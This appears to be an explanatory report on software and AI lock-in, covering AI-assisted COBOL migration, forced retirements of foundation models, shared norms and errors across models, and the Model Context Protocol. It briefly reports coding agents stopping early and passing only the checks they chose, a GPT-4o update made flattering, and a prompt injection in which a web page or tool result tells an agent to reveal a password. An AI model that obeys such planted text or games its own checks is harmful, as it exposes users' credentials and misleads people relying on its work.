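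Good tests for a migration check what a program does from the outside, so that the same tests work in both languages. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ben-Israel and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a benchmark for migrating whole programs. Without such tests, agents often stop too early. *Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested* describes 18 runs in which agents had to build software libraries. Agents that could not use the official checker produced genuine but incomplete libraries, because the tests they chose themselves did not cover the interactive behaviour.

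*What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from Factory, where agents first wrote their own standard for when the work would be complete and then rebuilt complex programs, nearly matching the originals. This suggests that agents can make up for some missing tests if they have to plan their checks in advance. But an agent can only include a rule in its standard if it has noticed the rule.

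Extracting business rules from real COBOL is difficult. A specialist writing for TechChannel had Claude Code try it on programs that process claims for Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people. One part of the code handled PTCA, a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. For each line of a claim, it searched a table for the treatment date and either updated the existing entry or added a new one. Claude's version only checked whether a PTCA marker was present and loaded the table. A migration based on that version would silently give wrong results for any claim with PTCA treatment on several dates. Repeated runs on the same code also produced different rules. The specialist's firm sells a competing tool, but anyone can compare the extracted rule with the code.

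A company without tests can create them by running the old and new systems on the same data and comparing the results. For example, before letting agents translate a client's old scientific software, Mistral AI's engineers built a system that compared the final results of both versions and the intermediate values that the client's engineers considered critical. This method works well for situations that occur in the data but can miss rare ones. If a rule affects one insurance claim in a million, a test on 100,000 claims has only about a 10% chance of including one that the rule affects.

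Real data can also be hard to obtain. In HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, a migration company that has worked with more than 400 customers says it has seen projects stall after the code was in the new language, for lack of real data to test it with. It also says that projects succeed or fail at the stage of finding out what the existing system does.

Cognition says that one large company moved a customs process from COBOL to Amazon's cloud service, and that others used its agent, Devin, to document millions of lines of code. It doesn't name the companies. But Cognition considers migrating a live transaction system beyond what an agent can do on its own. Since Cognition would profit from claiming the opposite, this is fairly strong evidence that Devin couldn't do so in April 2026.

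### AI also makes COBOL easier to keep

The same abilities help a company that stays with COBOL. A clear description of an old program is as useful for maintaining it as for replacing it. One of Cognition's customers used Devin to revise how hundreds of programs handle tax numbers. TechRadar's *Modernizing a COBOL system once required armies of consultants* raises the possibility that AI could keep COBOL running for a long time.

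Models are also getting better at writing new COBOL. In MultiLangBench, another OpenAI benchmark, a model has to build a working database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages. GPT-6 Astra passed 72.1% of the tests in COBOL, compared with 10.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If this carries over to real maintenance, the shortage of COBOL programmers, one of the main reasons for leaving the language, will matter less.

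Coding models still tend to use popular languages, however, which makes staying with an unusual one less attractive. In 2025 Twist and colleagues tested eight models on problems that could be solved in any language, and the models used Python in 90 to 97% of cases. They still used it 58% of the time when starting projects for which it was unsuitable. They also tended to use well-established libraries over newer ones. Models have far more public code to learn from in Python than in COBOL, and banks and governments keep most COBOL code private. If people use Python more because AI is good at it, they produce more Python code for later models to learn from. This is another form of increasing returns, and it could strengthen the lock-in of today's popular languages while weakening that of COBOL.

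How much this matters depends partly on how much code AI writes. In the United States, AI's share of Python contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub rose from 5% in 2022 to 29% at the end of 2024, according to a study reported by ITPro.

The gap in ability is narrowing, though. GPT-6 Astra scored above 83% in 19 of the 20 languages in MultiLangBench, all except COBOL. Researchers also taught GPT-5 to program in Idris, a language with only about 2,000 public code repositories. But the models in these tests were told which language to use. A model that can write good Fortran may still answer in Python when nobody specifies a language, so the preference that Twist and colleagues found could remain even if the gap in ability closes.

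### When both costs fall

AI makes it cheaper both to leave old software and to keep it, so a bank has to compare the two. This decision is simpler than replacing a shared standard because it doesn't depend on what others choose. The bank gains by leaving if the cost of migration plus the expected loss from a failure is less than what it would save by running the new system.

Suppose a bank will need a system for another ten years. The COBOL version costs $10 million a year to run, and a modern version would cost $4 million. Migration costs $80 million, with a 10% chance of a failure that costs a further $100 million, so the expected loss from failure is $10 million. The table shows how the choice changes as AI improves. Amounts are in millions of dollars and ignore interest.

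| Situation | Cost of leaving | Savings over ten years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 + 10 = 90 | 10 × (10 − 4) = 60 | stay |
| AI halves the cost of migration | 40 + 10 = 50 | 10 × (10 − 4) = 60 | leave |
| AI also cuts running costs to 7 and 3 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 10 × (7 − 3) = 40 | stay |
| Migration then falls to 25 | 25 + 10 = 35 | 10 × (7 − 3) = 40 | leave |
| Same, but the risk of failure is 20% | 25 + 20 = 45 | 10 × (7 − 3) = 40 | stay |

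Before AI, leaving COBOL costs the bank $30 million more than it saves. The bank switches only if AI reduces the cost of leaving by over $30 million more than it reduces the savings. When AI lowers both migration and running costs, the cost of leaving falls by $40 million and the savings fall by $20 million. That $20 million difference is too small, so the bank keeps COBOL even though leaving is 44% cheaper than before. The last row shows that even a cheap migration may not be worthwhile if the bank can't test it properly.

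Rapid progress can also be a reason to wait. If AI has only halved the cost of migration, to $40 million, the bank gains $10 million by leaving now. Suppose it expects that cost to fall to $30 million within a year. If it waits, it would save $6 million a year for nine years, or $54 million, and pay $30 million for the migration plus an expected loss of $10 million from failure, for a gain of $14 million. A year later it might face the same choice again. But if the last employee who understands the system retires in the meantime and the risk of failure rises from 10% to 15%, the gain from leaving a year later falls to $9 million, and the bank should start now.

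## What it takes to replace a foundation model

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that many products and services run on. Banks have kept COBOL for more than 60 years, but the leading foundation model rarely keeps its lead for three months. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's composite measure of model performance, for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, The Decoder reports in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

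Suppliers also withdraw their old models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its shutdown for December 2026, 16 months later. No single model, then, lasts the way a railway gauge does. If foundation models produce soft lock-in, the lock-in must come from something that outlasts each model, such as a customer's ties to the supplier or behavior that one model shares with the next.

### GPT-4o's two retirements

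When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

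OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. It announced the retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ordinary chats on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered a friendlier style and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the remaining attachment, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers and most users couldn't have chosen it. Even so, 0.1% of a service with hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people.

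Organisations could keep using the model in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers could still reach it through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send requests to a model. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the remaining text versions in the API. The first and last withdrawals are about 17 months apart.

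Users had different reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest against its removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and 6% expressed both attachment and practical dependence. One user called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". A larger study of roughly 57,000 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified about 10% as concerning user rights and AI governance, including how much power a supplier should have to change a model. Both studies cover people who joined a protest, so they are weak evidence of how common these concerns were among all users.

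Attachment to a model is an unusual barrier to switching. A typist who changes keyboards can regain her speed with practice, but someone who used GPT-4o as a companion may not regard a more capable model as the same companion. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called its successors "cold" and "soulless". Their attachment delayed GPT-4o's retirement but did not prevent it, because they could not keep the model running themselves.

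### A supplier's threat to leave Cursor

Cursor is a code editor whose users can choose between models from several suppliers. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying its models to the editor. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It proposed a cut-off on 12 November and withheld new models until then.

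To adapt to the loss of OpenAI's models, Cursor's users could switch to another supplier's model, install OpenAI's own coding extension in the editor, or pay OpenAI directly and enter their own API key. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) points out that a personal key would work for chat and some agent tasks but not for autocomplete, background agents or Cursor's command-line tool. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). He had a reason to play down the loss, but a supplier with such a small share would have had little power to lock users in.

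OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived, so the cut-off never happened, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The editor, now called Grok Build, offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family. The episode doesn't show how many developers would have left the editor to keep their model, or how many would have changed models to stay. It does show that software that offers many models still depends on each supplier's consent.

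### The Pentagon's seven months

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The order allowed six months to phase out existing uses.

Some agencies acted immediately. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff that it was disabling Claude but would preserve their user history, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. It had introduced Claude to all its staff only in December, under an agreement that charged each agency $1 for a year. Farrell and Klemperer's theory of switching costs predicts such introductory offers, but the department dropped Claude before Anthropic could benefit from this one.

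Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems when the order came to phase it out, according to an Axios report cited in ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. It was also part of Maven Smart System, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir operates. The Pentagon missed its late-August deadline and confirmed on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* quotes Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, who said the delay showed that such tools are "not just plug and play".

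Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said a few days later that the replacement had caused no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models it could run itself. Palantir wants customers to believe that its platform works with any model, but Kahn and Sankar may both be right, since a slow replacement can avoid disruption.

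The whole process took a little over seven months, and the technical work may have taken less. The United States attacked Iran the day after the order, which was a bad time to change an intelligence tool. The legal position was also uncertain until 25 September, when an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Even if all seven months were necessary, that is much less time than the decades Australia spent connecting its state capitals by standard-gauge railway.

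### The work behind a change of model

For most programs, changing the model's name in the code is enough for requests to go through, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Getting equally good answers can take much more work, because a company may have spent months adjusting its prompts (the instructions it sends with each request) to suit one model. A new model might follow a vague instruction more literally, or add an introduction where another program expects the text to start with a number.

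| What the company has built or agreed | What a change of model does to it |
|---|---|
| Prompts | They may need rewriting, because models respond differently to the same instruction |
| Tests | They remain useful if they check results, but staff must run them again |
| Fine-tuning (extra training on the company's own examples) | The company loses the tuned model but can reuse the examples |
| Stored user history | It usually stays with the service, and a rival may be unable to import all of it |
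| Security and legal approvals | A new supplier often needs a fresh review |
| Cloud contracts | A promise to spend money with one cloud provider favours the models it sells |
| Chips | They matter little to customers of a hosted model, but a company that runs its own may have to adapt its software |
| User attachment | The company can give notice or adjust the new model's style, but it cannot transfer the attachment |

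Good tests make the other changes easier, as they do in a COBOL migration. A company with 500 typical requests and a clear standard for good answers can compare five models in an afternoon, whereas one without them has to rely on customer complaints to find problems. The tests also have to remain usable after the switch. OpenAI planned to close its dashboard for such tests on 30 November 2026, so customers who relied on it had to move their testing elsewhere.

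Fine-tuned models depend even more on the supplier. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, every version that customers have fine-tuned from it stops working the same day. Customers who have kept their training examples can use them to train another model, but they still have to check the result.

After the order against Anthropic, government contractors also had to expect requests to certify that they did not use Claude in defence work, as the law firm Taft explains in Mondaq's *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products*. A contractor could replace the model in its main product in a day and still need weeks to find out whether an employee had used Claude to write part of a proposal.

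Replacing a model can also change what a company pays. Suppose a company sends GPT-5 mini 100 million tokens (the pieces of words in which suppliers measure text) a month and receives 10 million in reply. At the prices TecAdmin lists, it pays $45 a month. OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, would cost $150 for the same amount of text, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna would cost $15. The company therefore has good reason to test other models besides the one OpenAI recommends.

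Some suppliers move users to newer models automatically. TecAdmin reported that from 1 December 2026 Google would redirect requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones. Programs would keep working, but their answers, speed and costs could change without the owner noticing. OpenAI also moved old ChatGPT conversations and custom GPTs to its newer models. These automatic moves make it easier to leave a model but also to stay with its supplier, because the account, history and approvals remain in place.

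### How often customers switch

Usage data suggest that many developers change models readily. In *Demand for LLMs*, the economist Andrey Fradkin (2025) studied data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach models from many suppliers through one account. He found that new models gained users quickly and that their use levelled off within weeks. Apps also commonly used several models at once. But developers who choose OpenRouter probably want to switch easily, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how readily a hospital or an army would change models.

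A company can skip new leading models without being locked in. Suppose a new leading model arrives every seven weeks and is worth $1,000 a month more to the company than the previous one, while each switch costs $6,000 in testing and adjustment. If the company switches only at every fourth change, then over each cycle of four changes it gives up about $9,700 in benefits but saves $18,000, so waiting is better. If AI agents did most of the testing and reduced the cost of a switch to $2,000, waiting would save only $6,000, and switching every time would be better than skipping three models.

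Retirements also weaken lock-in to a particular model. In Arthur's model of adoption, each adopter chooses once and never reconsiders, but a customer whose AI model is about to disappear has to test a replacement anyway. This gives rivals a regular chance to win the customer. The existing supplier keeps an advantage, since its successor model needs no new contract and perhaps no new security review. Tools that work with many suppliers reduce that advantage, and so do shared protocols for connecting models to other software.

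Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters it learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The supplier of such an open-weight model can stop improving it but cannot switch off the copies that others already have. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months. For many tasks, a customer who switches to an open-weight model to avoid forced retirements therefore loses little capability, but it has to run the model itself or pay another company to do so.

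A company that uses an open-weight model can still come under pressure to replace it. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor later told US congressional committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. The committees also proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems. Without such pressure, open weights could make individual models last longer, because a company satisfied with an old one never has to replace it.

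### Whose values models express

A company can switch to another supplier's model and still get much the same answers. A norm, such as a view of how parents should treat children, could therefore persist through many models even if none of them lasts two years.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared how five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and people in more than 100 countries and territories answered questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as religion, trust and respect for authority. All five models gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The tendency lasted through about four years of releases, but all the models came from one supplier, and survey answers may not match the advice a model gives in a real conversation.

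Several processes could carry norms from one supplier's models to another's. Developers train on overlapping collections of web pages and books, so a view that is common in those texts will probably appear in many models. As more AI-written text appears online, later models also learn from the writing of earlier ones.

Distillation is a more direct route. A developer trains one model, the student, to produce answers similar to those of another, the teacher. If the teacher tends to recommend compromise in family disputes, the student will train on many examples of that advice. This also happens between companies. Musk has admitted that xAI trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. The new agreement over Cursor includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's outputs, which may limit such copying.

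*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation can transmit a preference even when the training text never mentions it. In one experiment, a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Norms are therefore more likely to spread between suppliers through the explicit content of the teacher's answers.

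Preference training can make models more alike even if developers don't copy each other. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict those choices, and adjust the main model so that its answers score higher. Suppose 60% of people prefer a cautious answer and 40% a bold one. A model that always gives the cautious answer gets a higher average score than one that varies its answers in proportion to people's tastes. If several suppliers use similar raters, their models may all learn to be cautious.

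### How similar different models are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured this similarity on open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. They collected about 26,000 such requests from real chatbot conversations and selected 100 for the main test. They studied more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times, with settings that encourage variety. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers scored how close the lists were. A score of 1 means that two answers have practically the same meaning.

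Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, almost as high as its 0.82 with Qwen-Max, another Chinese model. When the researchers asked all 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the 1,250 answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

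Random pairs of answers to different requests had similarity scores of 0.1 to 0.2, but this comparison exaggerates how similar the models' answers are, because two descriptions of an iPhone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem, whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues accept that the random pairs only indicate the scale. A fairer comparison would use answers to the same request from 50 different people. The repeated wording is harder to dismiss, since DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" for the same advertisement.

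The study cannot determine why the models agree, because suppliers keep their training methods private. Shared data and AI-written training text are both possible causes. The study's results on human preferences are consistent with preference training also being a cause. Across 31,250 judgements, with 25 people judging each item, reward models matched people's ratings less well where people disagreed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. Training a model to score well with these reward models could remove answers that a large minority would have liked.

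Models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

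Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and if the official answer is mistaken, good models will agree on an answer that the leaderboard counts as wrong. Even so, shared errors make a second model less useful for checking the first. Suppose each model gets 10% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent and each of three wrong answers were equally likely, the two would agree on a wrong answer about 0.3% of the time. If half of their errors were on the same questions and they chose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, this would rise to 3%.

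Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar systems. If ten employers each had an independent 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant, all ten would do so less than once in 100,000 cases. If they all used one model with the same error rate, all ten would reject the same 30% of suitable applicants. Real employers lie somewhere between these extremes, but switching suppliers would help less than it appears to if both suppliers' models make the same mistakes.

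### How quickly developers can change a model

The norms in today's models are not necessarily permanent. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone in opposite directions within a few months. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o much more flattering, then began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained. The model kept its reputation for flattery, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) mentions earlier criticism that one version was almost sycophantic. The switch to GPT-5 in August 2025 changed ChatGPT's tone so clearly that users protested the same day, and OpenAI used their feedback to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer.

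Customers can change some of a model's behaviour without retraining it. When Tao and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the later OpenAI models to answer as a person from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's survey results in 71 to 81% of countries and territories. This reduced a bias that had lasted through several versions, but most users would never think to add such a sentence.

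Developers can most easily correct traits that users notice and dislike. User demand can also preserve a trait. OpenAI made later models warmer after people said they missed GPT-4o's warmth. Sameness across answers is harder to notice. Someone who asks for a metaphor about time and gets a river may be happy with it, and has no way of knowing that thousands of other people got a river too. Sameness is also harder to remove with a simple setting. When Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method designed to produce more varied text, 81% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.7.

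## How the Model Context Protocol became a standard for AI agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared interface that lets AI models use other software, such as a calendar or a customer database. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and within about a year the company's main competitors supported it too. MCP makes it easier to switch models, because a new model can use the same connections as the old one. But the protocol itself could become hard to replace, since AI developers and toolmakers both build on it.

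### One interface instead of many connectors

A language model on its own can only write text. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that a model asked to arrange a meeting lists steps for the user to carry out and can't see whether they worked. To let the model act, a developer has to write a connector, which passes requests between the model's application and a tool.

Without a shared interface, connecting M applications to N tools takes up to M × N connectors. With one, each application and tool only has to support that interface, which takes about M + N pieces of work. For 5 applications and 40 tools, that is about 45 pieces of work instead of up to 200 connectors. A sixth application would add one piece of work instead of up to 40 connectors.

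Suppose a user asks an AI application about otters, and the application can reach a search tool through MCP.

1. The application asks the tool's server (the program that offers the tool) what it can do, and gives the answer to the model.
2. The model asks to use "search" with the query "otters".
3. The application sends the server a short message containing the tool's name and the query.
4. The server runs the search and sends back the results.
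5. The application adds the results to the text the model reads, and the model writes its answer.

The model never contacts the server directly, so the application can ask the user for permission before it sends anything.

### How competitors came to share it

OpenAI had adopted MCP across its products by March 2025 and Google DeepMind followed soon afterwards, according to Avaya, which makes call-centre software that supports the protocol. Adoption let OpenAI use servers that developers had already written for Anthropic's models. A company with hundreds of millions of users also gives toolmakers a much stronger reason to adopt the protocol than a single adopter does in Arthur's model, where each one adds the same small benefit for the next.

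Competitors still had reason to worry that Anthropic might change the protocol to suit its own models. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which manages shared software projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported that it had nearly 150 member organisations by March 2026 and 305 by 22 October.

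At the time of the transfer, MCP had 10,000 active servers, and developers were downloading its software development kits (ready-made code for building clients and servers) over 97 million times a month, according to *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025). By July 2026, monthly downloads of the main kits had risen to nearly 500 million, the Model Context Protocol project announced (2026). Downloads exaggerate the number of users because automated systems may fetch the same kit every time they rebuild a program. Requests to tools are a better measure. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many of these requests through MCP in August 2026 as in January, according to ITmedia's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域”*, although the increase may partly reflect a low starting point.

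### Early choices that had to change

Anthropic first designed MCP to connect one application to a server on the same computer, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains in its guide to the 2026 revision. Some of the original design choices worked badly once companies began running servers for many users over the internet.

Earlier versions of the protocol used sessions. An application exchanged introductory messages with a server and received a session number, which it had to include in every later request. A busy service runs many copies of its server, so its operators had to send each user back to the same copy or let all the copies share their session records. The version of 28 July 2026 removed sessions. Each request now carries the information that the application used to give at the start, so any copy can handle it. If a tool needs to keep track of something, such as a shopping basket,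 it can give the model a basket number to include in later requests.

Authentication caused more work. A server on the internet has to identify the application sending a request and determine whose data it may open, and developers told the project that they spent most of their integration time on this. In earlier versions, an application could register itself automatically with each new login service, but login services often misclassified desktop programs as websites and rejected them. The July revision requires applications to specify their type. It also begins to phase out automatic registration in favour of a method in which the application publishes a description of itself that login services can read.

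The revision also fixes a security flaw. Because one MCP application connects to many servers, an attacker who runs one login service might trick the application into handing over a login code issued by another. Applications must now check which service sent a response before using the code.

These changes broke existing programs. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the draft version says that removing sessions "needed a clean break". Developers have to change their code if it relies on session numbers, uses an experimental feature for long tasks, or checks for one particular error number. Jones (2026), who works for the foundation, accepted that "implementers have work to do". The project hasn't estimated the total work, but it updated the official kits for four programming languages, which spares developers some of it.

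Breaking compatibility early probably took less work than doing it later would have. If each of the 10,000 servers active in December 2025 needed two days of work, the revision would take 20,000 working days. With ten times as many servers, it would take 200,000. The project has now promised at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. This makes MCP safer to build on, but future mistakes will take longer to correct.

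### Other ways for agents to reach software

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in 2025, lets agents work with one another. A travel-booking agent might use MCP to read its user's calendar and A2A to send a rebooking request to an airline's agent. The two protocols complement each other more than they compete, but their uses can overlap. MCP's extension for long tasks lets a server accept a job and report back later, which is much like delegating work to another agent.

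| Method | What the agent reaches | What the other side has to provide | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Tools and data | An MCP server | Someone has to build and run the server |
| A2A | Other agents | An agent that supports A2A | Both sides need compatible agents |
| Command line | Programs on a computer | Nothing new, if the program accepts typed commands | Access is often broader than the task needs |
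| Web pages | Sites made for people | Nothing new | Slower, and the site may block the agent |

Coding agents often don't need a special protocol like MCP. To see the recent changes to a program, an agent can run "git log", a command the model has probably learned in training because it appears in many public examples. But an agent with unrestricted access to the command line may be able to delete files as well as read them. A hospital that wants an agent to look up appointments would do better with an MCP server that offers only that function.

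### Can agents translate between any two systems?

If agents can work with almost any interface, it may matter much less which standard wins. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) argues that agents make connecting different services much cheaper and almost impossible for a platform to prevent. An agent can read the documentation of two programs and write code to convert data between their formats. If a platform offers no interface for programs, the agent can click through the same pages as a person. A company could then no longer keep its customers simply by making their data hard to move.

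The evidence for the second ability has improved quickly. On WebArena, a test of website tasks, the best agents' success rate rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. Newer agents probably do better. But if each result were independent, an agent with a 71.6% success rate would complete three such tasks in a row only about 37% of the time. People would do so about 48% of the time, so the test is hard for them too.

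ITmedia's *「48ドルの返金が4800ドルに」 AIエージェントの暴走を止める、本番運用の勘所* describes a hard-to-notice error that Jones asked a conference audience to imagine in September 2026. An agent owes a customer 4,800 cents but drops the word "cents" when it calls the payment tool, so the customer receives $4,800 instead of $48. A standard message format doesn't prevent this, because 4,800 is a valid number in either unit. The tool's designers could reduce the risk by requiring the unit or setting a maximum refund.

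Agents also bring new security problems. A malicious web page can contain text that tells the agent to reveal a password, and the agent may treat this as an instruction from its user. MCP doesn't remove this danger, because tool results also become part of the model's input.

The cost depends on how the agent translates. If it writes a conversion program once, a company can run that program thousands of times for almost nothing. An agent that works through web pages has to run the model again for every task. At the same conference, the foundation's director compared leading models that cost over $3 per test task with somewhat weaker ones that cost $0.10 or less. At those prices, 10,000 tasks a month would cost over $30,000 with the leading models and at most $1,000 with the weaker ones. Cheaper models make translation by agents more practical, provided that checking their work for mistakes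 doesn't use up the savings.

Marro and Torr acknowledge most of these problems and consider them solvable. They also warn that lock-in could move to the agents themselves. If people do all their shopping through one company's agent, that company could favour shops that pay it, and its users might find it hard to take their history and preferences to another agent.

### When platforms block agents

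Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity tests the claim that platforms can't keep agents out. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued in November 2025. In March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site, but the order never took effect because Perplexity appealed.

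On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. The ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents may use online platforms for their users, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. The court held in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) that Perplexity had probably not broken the federal law against computer hacking. The user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges also noted that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

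The court left the ruling in place in September, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 1 December the trial judge dismissed parts of Amazon's revised lawsuit but let its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

The appeals court's ruling covers only one kind of claim on the facts of this case. It does not give agents a right to use Amazon, which can still restrict them through its terms of service. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) advises retailers to prohibit agents in their terms of service and to improve the software that detects them. The dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to label its assistant's visits. Amazon could have used such a label to block the assistant. Marro and Torr want agents to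 carry identification and signed permissions, which would make agents safer but also help platforms block them.

Agents therefore weaken soft lock-in more than enforced lock-in. They make it easier to connect to a platform or move data out of it, and the difficulty of doing so is a source of soft lock-in. They do much less when the owner enforces lock-in by closing accounts or taking agent developers to court. If agents make leaving easy, a platform that once kept customers because leaving took great effort may rely more on enforcement.

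### How entrenched MCP is

Rapid growth alone doesn't show that MCP is entrenched, because developers would also adopt a protocol that was useful and easy to leave. The July revision shows that the maintainers can still correct MCP's design, but developers who put up with broken programs may have stayed because leaving would have been worse.

For now, leaving MCP looks fairly easy. In the earlier example, moving 5 applications and 40 tools to a new protocol would take 45 pieces of work, but a single gateway between the protocols could let all the applications reach all the tools immediately. Marro and Torr recommend such gateways, and AI could help write them. Gateways could also keep MCP in use for longer, much as address translation did for IPv4.

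MCP is now the default choice, but it probably isn't locked in. If developers considered a rival clearly better but kept building for MCP because everyone else used it, that network effect would be stronger evidence of lock-in. The maintainers could next try to remove old features from the protocol in July 2027 at the earliest. If they have to keep those features because too many programs still depend on them, the protocol will have become harder to change. Toolmakers could entrench MCP further by closing their other interfaces, since agents without MCP would then have to use their web pages or do without their tools.

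## How far AI-assisted writing is making language and ideas alike

Texts that people write with AI tend to resemble each other more than texts they write alone. The evidence is stronger for vocabulary and style than for ideas, partly because researchers disagree about how to measure ideas. Different AI models often give similar answers, but people can edit or ignore those answers, so studies of models alone cannot show how much human writing has changed.

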